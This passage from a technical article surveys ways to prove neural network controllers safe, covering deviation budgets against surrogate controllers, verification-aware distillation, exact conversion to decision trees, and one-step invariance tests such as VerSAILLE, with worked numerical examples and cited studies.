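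The budget also depends on how carefully the verifier analyses the surrogate. Fabiani and Goulart (2022), in *Robust stabilization of polytopic systems via fast and reliable neural network-based approximations*, calculate it with a formula for linear plants whose coefficients vary within known limits. They measure each state x by the factor Ψ(x) by which one must scale the invariant set S to put x on its boundary. The verified controller multiplies Ψ by at most λ < 1 at every step, and a deviation of size ε adds at most τ·ε. The set S therefore remains invariant under the network if

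λ + τ·ε ≤ 1, or ε ≤ (1 − λ)/τ.

For the scalar plant without disturbance, λ is 0.5 and τ is 1, so the budget is 0.5. The disturbance of 0.1 reduces it to 0.4.

Fabiani and Goulart obtain τ by multiplying two norms, one for the input's effect on the state and one for the state's effect on Ψ. This ignores the directions of the two effects and can make the budget smaller than necessary. Suppose S allows positions up to 0.1 and velocities up to 1, and one unit of input changes the next velocity by one unit and the next position not at all. Ψ is then ten times as sensitive to position as to velocity, so the product of the norms is 10. But the input affects only the velocity, so the correct τ is 1 and the true budget is ten times the computed one. An engineer should check whether τ is overestimated in this way before concluding that the deviation is too large.

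### When the upper bound fits the budget

In all ten of Fabiani and Goulart's test problems, the network's largest deviation from the controller it imitates was well below the budget. The controller solves an optimisation problem at every step, and mixed-integer search gives the largest deviation exactly, so the lower and upper bounds coincide. In the closest case, the deviation was 0.0063, less than 9 percent of the budget of 0.0726.

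These problems were small, each with two state variables and one input, and the networks had two hidden layers of two to four neurons. The search took 76 to 164 seconds, increasing with the number of faces of S, which ranged from 6 to 30.

The vertical drone of Alsmeier and colleagues has much less room. Its predictive controller tolerates a thrust error of 3 newtons, and the network's largest error on the training states was 1.92. With Lipschitz constants of 20 for the predictive controller and 23.22 for the network, and training states at most 0.0222 apart from any state in the region, the upper bound is

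1.92 + 43.22 · 0.0222 ≈ 2.88.

This is below 3, but the predictive controller's constant is an estimate. The bound holds only if the true constant is below about 25.

The drone example also shows why the search for a lower bound should cover the whole region. The largest error on 100 simulated trajectories was 1.35, less than half the budget, but the error at one of the training states was 1.92.

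### When the budget lies between the bounds

If the drone's training states had been twice as far apart, the upper bound would have been 3.84 newtons. The result would be inconclusive because the budget of 3 newtons would lie between 1.92 and 3.84. The remedy is the finer grid that Alsmeier and colleagues used, which has about four times as many states.

Tightening the bound on the deviation sometimes takes less computation than refining the tree. Suppose the four-leaf tree has a budget of 0.225 and the network is −0.7x + 0.05 sin(10x). A search finds a deviation of 0.2229 at x = 0.5. One sample in the middle of each leaf, combined with the network's Lipschitz constant of 1.2, gives an upper bound of about 0.35, which is above the budget. The proof can still succeed if the upper bound is within about 0.002 of the true maximum. A grid of 147 samples per leaf, or 588 in total, guarantees this.

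Using the eight-leaf tree from the grid calculation makes all of this unnecessary, because its upper bound of 0.2 is well below its budget of 0.31. A better surrogate can therefore save more work than a better bound when the lower bound is just below the budget.

### When the lower bound exceeds the budget

If the lower bound exceeds the budget, the network may be unsafe, or the argument may be too weak to prove it safe. For example, the safe network −1.2x and the unsafe network that always returns 0 both exceed the budget of the surrogate −0.7x. The engineer can run the network from the state that the search found, with the worst disturbance. A violation proves that the network is unsafe from that state, but a safe run only suggests that the argument is too weak.

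The state found by the search may also lie in a part of S that the engineer can exclude. For example, a network might return −0.7x when |x| ≤ 0.9 and 0 otherwise. Its deviation on [−1, 1] is 0.7, well over the budget. On the smaller set [−0.9, 0.9], the deviation is zero and the budget is 0.35, so the proof transfers for every starting state in that set.

For probabilities, the permitted disagreement rate plays the role of the budget. In the drone search of Farooq and Iqbal, the measured rate is 600 times higher, so a more precise estimate of it cannot help. A more rigorous proof for the trees would make matters worse. Farooq and Iqbal estimate that using confidence intervals instead of single estimated probabilities would raise the trees' collision bound from 0.3 to about 0.8 percent. The permitted disagreement rate would then fall from 0.000035 to

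(0.01 − 0.008)/200 = 0.00001,

or one disagreement in 100,000 decisions.

### Changing the surrogate

Wang, Huang and Zhu (2020), in *Energy-Efficient Control Adaptation with Safety Guarantees for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, turned an empty guarantee into a useful one by changing the surrogate. Their plant is the Van der Pol oscillator, a nonlinear test system with two state variables, both of which must stay between −2 and 2. They approximated a neural controller by Bernstein polynomials, added the error bound to the oscillator's disturbance and searched for a robust invariant set. With the controller's output scaled to [−1, 1], they obtained the following results:

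| Surrogate | Error bound | Invariant set | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One polynomial of degree 3 | 0.27 | empty | – |
| One polynomial of degree 7 | 0.163 | small | 41 hours |
| Three polynomials of degree 3 | 0.102 | much larger | 2 hours |

Raising the polynomial degree soon stopped reducing the error bound, which was already 0.169 at degree 5. Dividing the state space into three boxes, each with its own cubic polynomial, reduced the error further and kept the invariant-set computation manageable.

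The error bounds alone do not show why the result was empty. The single cubic polynomial may have differed from the network by 0.27 somewhere, or the bound may have been loose. Changing the polynomial changes both the deviation and its bound, so distinguishing these cases requires a search for the largest actual deviation.

The method used to find the invariant set may also have contributed. It can find only sets described by a single polynomial inequality, so an empty result does not prove that no invariant set exists, and the sets it finds may be smaller than necessary. Wang and colleagues let a program switch between this network and a second one, always choosing a controller whose invariant set contained the current state. In their simulations, every run stayed safe even when the disturbance was twice as large as the proof allows. But random disturbances rarely include the worst sequence,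 so these runs suggest, but do not prove, that the sets could have been larger.

Measuring the oscillator's budget by bisection would take about ten runs of the invariant-set computation. If each run took as long as the published one, the measurement would take 20 hours for the three cubic polynomials and 17 days for the polynomial of degree 7.

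## Testing the network against the surrogate's safe set directly

A single deviation budget for a whole region can be no larger than the smallest deviation limit of any state in it. In the scalar example, that limit is at the edge of [−1, 1], where the surrogate −0.7x allows a deviation of only 0.4. Near the centre, even a badly wrong input can't push the plant out of the interval in one step. If the deviation bound exceeds the budget, an engineer can use the extra room near the centre before changing the surrogate or giving up the comparison.

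### A budget for each state

Under the network, the next state is 0.5x + e(x) + w. It stays in [−1, 1] for every allowed disturbance if

|e(x)| ≤ 0.9 − 0.5|x|.

The budget is therefore 0.9 at the centre and falls to 0.4 at the edge. The proof of the invariance theorem still works because at each step it uses only the deviation at the current state.

Suppose a network saves energy by returning 0 while |x| ≤ 0.7 and returns −0.7x elsewhere. Its deviation reaches 0.49 at |x| = 0.7, so it fails the test with a single budget of 0.4. But the budget at that point is 0.55, so the network is safe. It could safely return 0 up to |x| = 0.75, where the deviation and the budget are both 0.525.

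For a linear plant x⁺ = Ax + Bu + w with one input, and a set S described by inequalities a_i·x ≤ 1, the budget at x is

ε*(x) = min over i of [1 − a_i·(Ax + Bκ(x)) − max_w a_i·w] / |a_i·B|.

The numerator is the room left at face i of S after the surrogate's step and the worst disturbance. The denominator measures how strongly the input pushes towards that face. Faces with a_i·B = 0 are excluded because the deviation doesn't affect them. If the surrogate is linear, ε*(x) is the smallest of several linear functions, so its lowest value on a box is at a corner. A verifier can then compute each box's budget from its corners and compare it with a deviation bound for that box alone.

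The network −1.2x still fails the test because the size of its deviation, 0.5|x|, exceeds the limit of 0.9 − 0.5|x| once |x| is above 0.9. The test ignores the deviation's direction, although at x = 1 the plant tolerates larger negative deviations than positive ones, with a range from −1.4 to 0.4.

### Distilling for closeness

If the deviation exceeds even these budgets, the engineer can distil again, this time aiming for a small worst-case error and a surrogate that is easy to verify.

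Fan, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Verification-Aware Knowledge Distillation for Neural-Network Controlled Systems*, train the new network to imitate the old one and to have a small Lipschitz constant. At each training step, they compute one gradient for each goal. If the gradients broadly agree, the step follows the direction halfway between them. If they conflict, the step reduces the imitation error when that error is above a chosen limit, and the Lipschitz constant otherwise.

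They tested this on a simulated car that has to steer around an obstacle to a target area in 40 steps. The original network has two hidden layers of 20 neurons, and the retrained ones have the same structure. The reachability tool ReachNN gave these results:

| Network | Lipschitz constant | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 244.3 | no proof, stopped at step 15 | 13 hours |
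| Retrained | 100.0 | no proof, stopped at step 34 | 3.8 hours |
| Retrained further | 13.1 | proof for all 40 steps | 1.3 hours |

A second tool, Verisig, did not prove any of the three networks safe, but it reached step 18 for the network with a constant of 17.1 and only step 6 for the one with a constant of 348.6. Fan, Huang and colleagues also offer the retraining as an option in their tool ReachNN\*.

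The proof covers only the retrained network, which replaces the original as the car's controller. The flattest retrained network also turns more slowly than the original and passes closer to the obstacle.

Flattening the surrogate helps less when the proof is about the original network, because the grid bound adds the two controllers' constants and the original's stays at 244.3. Reducing the surrogate's constant from 244.3 to 13.1 lowers the sum from 488.6 to 257.4. With the car's three state variables, that cuts the number of samples by a factor of about seven.

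A surrogate that is much flatter than the network must also deviate from it somewhere. If the network's output changes by D between two states a distance h apart, the surrogate's changes by at most L_κ·h, so at one of the two states the deviation is at least

(D − L_κ·h)/2.

For example, suppose a network's output drops from 0.5 at x = −0.05 to −0.5 at x = 0.05. Every surrogate with a Lipschitz constant of 1 deviates from the network by at least 0.45 at one of these points, which exceeds the single budget of 0.4. A separate budget for each state allows the drop, because the surrogate −0.7x has a budget of 0.875 at these points.

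Some tasks need a steep controller. *Verification in the Loop* (2021) gives the example of adaptive cruise control, which it therefore splits between a neural network that avoids the unsafe region in a few steps and a linear controller that then approaches the goal.

*Cocktail* lowers the student network's Lipschitz constant by adversarial training. It shifts each training state in the direction that most increases the student's error, but keeps the teacher's output at the original state as the target. It also penalises large weights. Compared with plain distillation, this reduced the constant from 20.5 to 7.6 for the Van der Pol oscillator, from 12.1 to 7.1 for a system with three state variables, and from 126.1 to 72.5 for a cart-pole. Computing an invariant set for the oscillator took 32 minutes instead of about 11 hours. For the three-variable system, the verifier crashed after 12 reachable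 sets with the plainly distilled network, but finished within minutes with the adversarially trained one.

Here too, the student replaces its teacher. The training penalises steepness, but transferring the proof requires a penalty on the deviation between the two controllers. An engineer could build one by searching for the state shift d that maximises |π(x + d) − κ(x + d)|. Chen, Mo and colleagues target closeness more directly in *Approximate Bisimulation Relation Restoration for Neural Networks Based On Knowledge Distillation*. They compute an error bound between two networks, relate it to the distillation loss, and train to reduce it. Whatever the training method, a verifier still has to prove the final deviation bound.

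Splitting the state space also helps, especially if each part keeps its own error bound. *Cocktail* gives each part its own polynomial when a single one fits too poorly, but it adds the largest error to the disturbance everywhere. With separate bounds, the engineer needs a precise surrogate only where the budget is small. For the network −0.7x, a tree needed four equal leaves, but three unequal leaves are enough if the thresholds are at −0.45 and 0.45. The middle leaf returns 0 and deviates by up to 0.315, so the next state is at most 0.54 + 0.315 + 0.1 = 0.955. The outer leaves are narrower and deviate by at most 0.1925, so the next state from there is at most 0.985.

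### Converting the network exactly

The deviation is zero if the tree computes the same function as the network. A network of ReLU neurons is linear on every region where the same neurons are active, so a tree can first determine the region and then apply its formula. The three-neuron network from the mixed-integer example becomes a tree with three leaves:

- −0.7x for x ≤ 0
- −0.9x for x between 0 and 0.5
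- −0.3x − 0.3 for x ≥ 0.5

Three neurons have eight combinations of active and inactive, but only these three occur.

*Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers to Decision Tree Controllers* (Chang, Dahlin and colleagues, 2023) automates this for networks that choose from a list of actions. Starting with all states, the program looks for a neuron that is active in some parts of the current region and inactive in others, and splits the region along that boundary. Once no such neuron remains, it splits the region wherever the highest-scoring action changes. It uses linear programming to detect empty regions and doesn't build branches for them. Chang and colleagues prove that the tree and the network choose the same action in every state. A proof about the tree therefore also holds for the network, which can stay in use.

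The tree is easier to verify because the conversion has already accounted for the neurons, leaving conditions that involve only the state. A solver that works with the network needs extra variables for every neuron at every time step. Verifying the tree was up to 21 times as fast for MountainCar, in which an underpowered car has to reach the top of a hill, and up to twice as fast for CartPole. The speed-up increased with the number of layers.

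The networks were small, with hidden layers of up to 32 neurons, and each took less than a minute to convert. Verification was still slow over long horizons. When the whole run was encoded in one formula, the solver took more than 60,000 seconds beyond 38 steps for a MountainCar network with a single hidden neuron, and beyond 64 steps for its three-leaf tree. For CartPole, it could not finish within that time for any controller beyond 10 steps. The reported speed-ups come from computing reachable sets one or two steps at a time, over 200 steps for MountainCar and 25 for CartPole. Chang and colleagues used their own solver and left a fuller comparison with leading verifiers to future work.

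The tree's size also limits the method. The bound on the number of nodes includes a factor for each hidden layer, equal to the layer's width raised to the number of state variables. Doubling the width of one layer multiplies the bound by 4 for MountainCar's two variables, by 16 for CartPole's four, and by 4,096 for a quadrotor with twelve.

### Testing one step of the network

A surrogate's safety proof supplies an invariant set S. The engineer can keep S, discard the surrogate and ask a verifier whether the network also keeps every state of S inside S. Let U(x) be the set of inputs that do so at x:

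U(x) = {u : f(x, u, w) is in S for every allowed w}.

S is robust invariant under the network if and only if π(x) is in U(x) for every x in S. A deviation budget, by contrast, can exclude networks that keep S invariant.

In the scalar example with S = [−1, 1], the condition is

|1.2x + π(x)| ≤ 0.9.

At x = 1, the allowed inputs run from −2.1 to −0.3. The network −1.2x has a deviation of 0.5, which exceeds the budget of 0.4, but it passes because the left-hand side is zero everywhere. Every network −kx with k between 0.3 and 2.1 also passes. The unsafe network that always returns 0 fails.

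The test also avoids the double counting in the transfer from a decision tree. The two-leaf tree keeps [−1, 1] invariant, but its budget is only 0.05, which is too small for the network −0.7x. The direct test needs only the interval from the tree's proof, and the network passes easily because |1.2x − 0.7x| is at most 0.5 on that interval.

For a linear plant and a set S with inequalities a_i·x ≤ 1, the verifier has to show for every face i that

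a_i·(Ax + Bπ(x)) ≤ 1 − max_w a_i·w

for every x in S. This adds only a linear layer to the network, so mixed-integer search and bound propagation work as they do for the deviation. For a nonlinear plant, the verifier must also bound f, which the tool described by Li and colleagues can do. A separate deviation bound is still useful if the verifier can't combine the network with the plant's equation, or if the engineer wants to reuse one bound for several plants.

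A network that fails the test may still be safe on another set. The surrogate −0.7x keeps [−0.2, 0.2] invariant, but the network −0.5x does not, because it can take the state from 0.2 to 0.24. The network does keep [−1, 1] invariant. The engineer can try several sets, each requiring only a one-step query.

### Sets computed from the plant alone

The set S can also be computed without a surrogate. A *controlled invariant set* is a set in which some controller can keep the plant forever, and computing it requires only the plant, the limits and the disturbance. *Computing the Maximal Controlled Invariant Set for Neural Network Control Systems* (2026) approximates the largest such set from inside and outside for plants whose model is partly a neural network. It searches over a finite number of representative inputs instead of all inputs.

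Leaving the largest controlled invariant set is more serious than leaving a surrogate's set, because the disturbance can then force a violation whatever the controller does afterwards. Suppose the scalar plant's actuator is limited to |u| ≤ 0.25. The largest controlled invariant set within [−1, 1] is then [−0.75, 0.75]. If a network lets the state reach 0.8, the worst disturbance pushes it beyond 1 after nine steps, even if the controller applies full correction at every step.

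The test is hardest to pass on the largest set. At x = 0.75, the only allowed input is −0.25, so a network that returns −0.24 there fails. On the smaller set [−0.5, 0.5], the allowed inputs at x = 0.5 range from −0.25 to −0.2. A surrogate that resembles the network can help identify a set with this kind of margin.

### VerSAILLE

VerSAILLE extends the one-step test to plants that move continuously between the controller's decisions. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, start from a *control envelope*, which is a rule that allows several actions in each state instead of choosing one. The method has three steps:

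1. An engineer proves with the theorem prover KeYmaera X that the plant stays safe forever whichever allowed action occurs. The proof includes an invariant set. Engineers can also take such a proof from the control literature.
2. A program called ModelPlex derives a formula, the *monitor*, that is true exactly when an action is allowed in the current state.
3. A network verifier searches the invariant set for a state in which the network's action violates the monitor. If none exists, the network's own closed loop is safe for all time.

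One example in the paper is a car approaching another that drives at constant speed. In a simplified version with a closing speed of 20 metres per second and maximum braking of 5 metres per second squared, the car uses 40 metres of the gap to slow to the other car's speed. If the controller decides every half second, coasting until the next decision uses another 10 metres, so coasting requires a gap of more than 50 metres. Accelerating at 2 metres per second squared for that half second requires about 54. At a gap of 52 metres, the envelope therefore allows coasting and braking but not this acceleration. The network can choose among the allowed actions, for example to save fuel.

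Braking distance depends on the square of the speed, but most network verifiers accept only linear conditions. Teuber and colleagues therefore developed Mosaic, which replaces nonlinear conditions with piecewise linear approximations and splits the query into simple ones. If the network verifier finds a counterexample, Mosaic checks the original condition exactly on the surrounding region where the network is linear. This removes false alarms caused by the approximation. For the cruise-control networks, Mosaic either proved safety or listed all the counterexamples in 47 to 300 seconds.

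The largest test used aircraft collision-avoidance networks of the kind for which Katz and colleagues bounded a collision probability. Each network handles one previous advisory and has six hidden layers of 45 neurons. Teuber and colleagues took the envelope and invariant from an earlier proof, assumed that the other aircraft flies level, and left out the advisory "clear of conflict". Of the eight networks, only those for "do not climb" and "do not descend" passed, and verification took about 20 minutes for each. The other six failed, with between 5,259 and 49,428 counterexample regions each. For each failed network, the verifier took 2 to 83 minutes to find the first region and 3.7 to 5.5 hours to list them all. In one counterexample, the network reverses an earlier advisory to climb, and the aircraft nearly collide six seconds later.

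A partial search found counterexamples even for the two successful networks when intruders climb or descend, so their proof covers only level flight. These networks, with 270 ReLU neurons each, were the largest the method had verified, and the worst-case effort doubles with every additional neuron.

The invariant and the network may also use different variables. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) applies VerSAILLE to a network whose inputs are the positions and speeds of two cars, while the invariant also contains their accelerations and two clocks. The engineer has to express the invariant in terms of the network's inputs before a verifier can run the query.

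### Three lane-keeping controllers

A controlled invariant set can also expose faults that ordinary tests miss. *Using control synthesis to generate corner cases* (2018) describes an early, simulation-based version of this kind of test. It starts lane-keeping and cruise controllers on the boundary of such a set, where a controller has the least room for error, and checks for violations. The controllers were deliberately left untuned, so their failures show only that the search method can find faults.

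Researchers have since replaced the simulations with a network verifier and applied the one-step test to three neural lane-keeping controllers. The verifier found counterexamples for all three within minutes, even where the network performed as well as a model predictive controller under normal conditions.

In lane keeping, the disturbance comes from the curvature of the road. An ordinary robust invariant set assumes that the road can bend in the worst direction without warning. But a camera on the car can capture the next stretch of road and give the controller advance information about some of the disturbances, called *preview*. The study's main change was to include preview in the safe set, which then covered more of the situations that occur in real driving, and the verifier raised fewer false alarms.

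For the scalar plant with |u| ≤ 0.25, the state 0.9 is outside [−0.75, 0.75], so a test without preview counts it as unsafe. If the controller knows that the next disturbance is −0.1, full correction takes the plant to 1.08 − 0.25 − 0.1 = 0.73, back inside the interval. *On the Value of Preview Information For Safety Control* (2021) shows the same effect for a simulated car with five steps of preview. A program corrected the steering whenever the car would otherwise have left the safe set. The car stayed in its lane when the program used the safe set computed with preview, but left the lane at the second step when it used the set that ignores preview.

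### When the surrogate is worth the detour

The direct test uses the surrogate mainly to find the candidate set S. Finding an invariant set takes many rounds, each of which needs less computation with a small controller than with the network. The network then only has to pass a one-step query. If the engineer retrains the network, S stays the same and only the query has to run again.

This division also suits proofs over unlimited time. *Closing the Loop* (2026) verifies the network's loop from the start by branch and bound, but only over a fixed number of steps. Teuber and colleagues point out that such tools also have a problem when the starting states fill the whole controllable region. Even a small over-approximation then crosses the region's boundary, and the proof fails there even though the network may be safe.

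The surrogate is unnecessary if the engineer can obtain S another way, such as from the plant model or the network's own loop. Harapanahalli and colleagues use the network's loop, following two opposite corners of a box as a single trajectory of a larger system. If the corners initially move inwards, the box is invariant and the trajectory produces a family of nested invariant boxes. They demonstrated this on a leader-follower system with eight state variables.

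An engineer who can still train the network has even less need for a surrogate. In *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification*, Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett (2025) compute bounds on the reachable sets during training and penalise large ones. For a simulated vehicle, the computed set at step 23 lay inside the one at step 22, which proves that the vehicle never leaves the step-22 set. *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (2026) trains the controller together with a function V of the state, then uses bisection to find the largest ρ for which a verifier can prove the set V(x) ≤ ρ invariant. *BernBRS* (2026) describes a controller with 17 inputs and 128 hidden neurons, trained with a penalty on how widely its actions can vary over a small region of states. The verifier works on this network without distillation.

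The case for a surrogate is therefore strongest when the network is fixed, its closed loop is too hard to analyse over many steps, and the plant model alone gives no suitable set. Even then, the network must be small enough for a one-step query over all of S. If the controller reads camera images, both this query and a deviation bound valid for every state would need a model of the image at every state.
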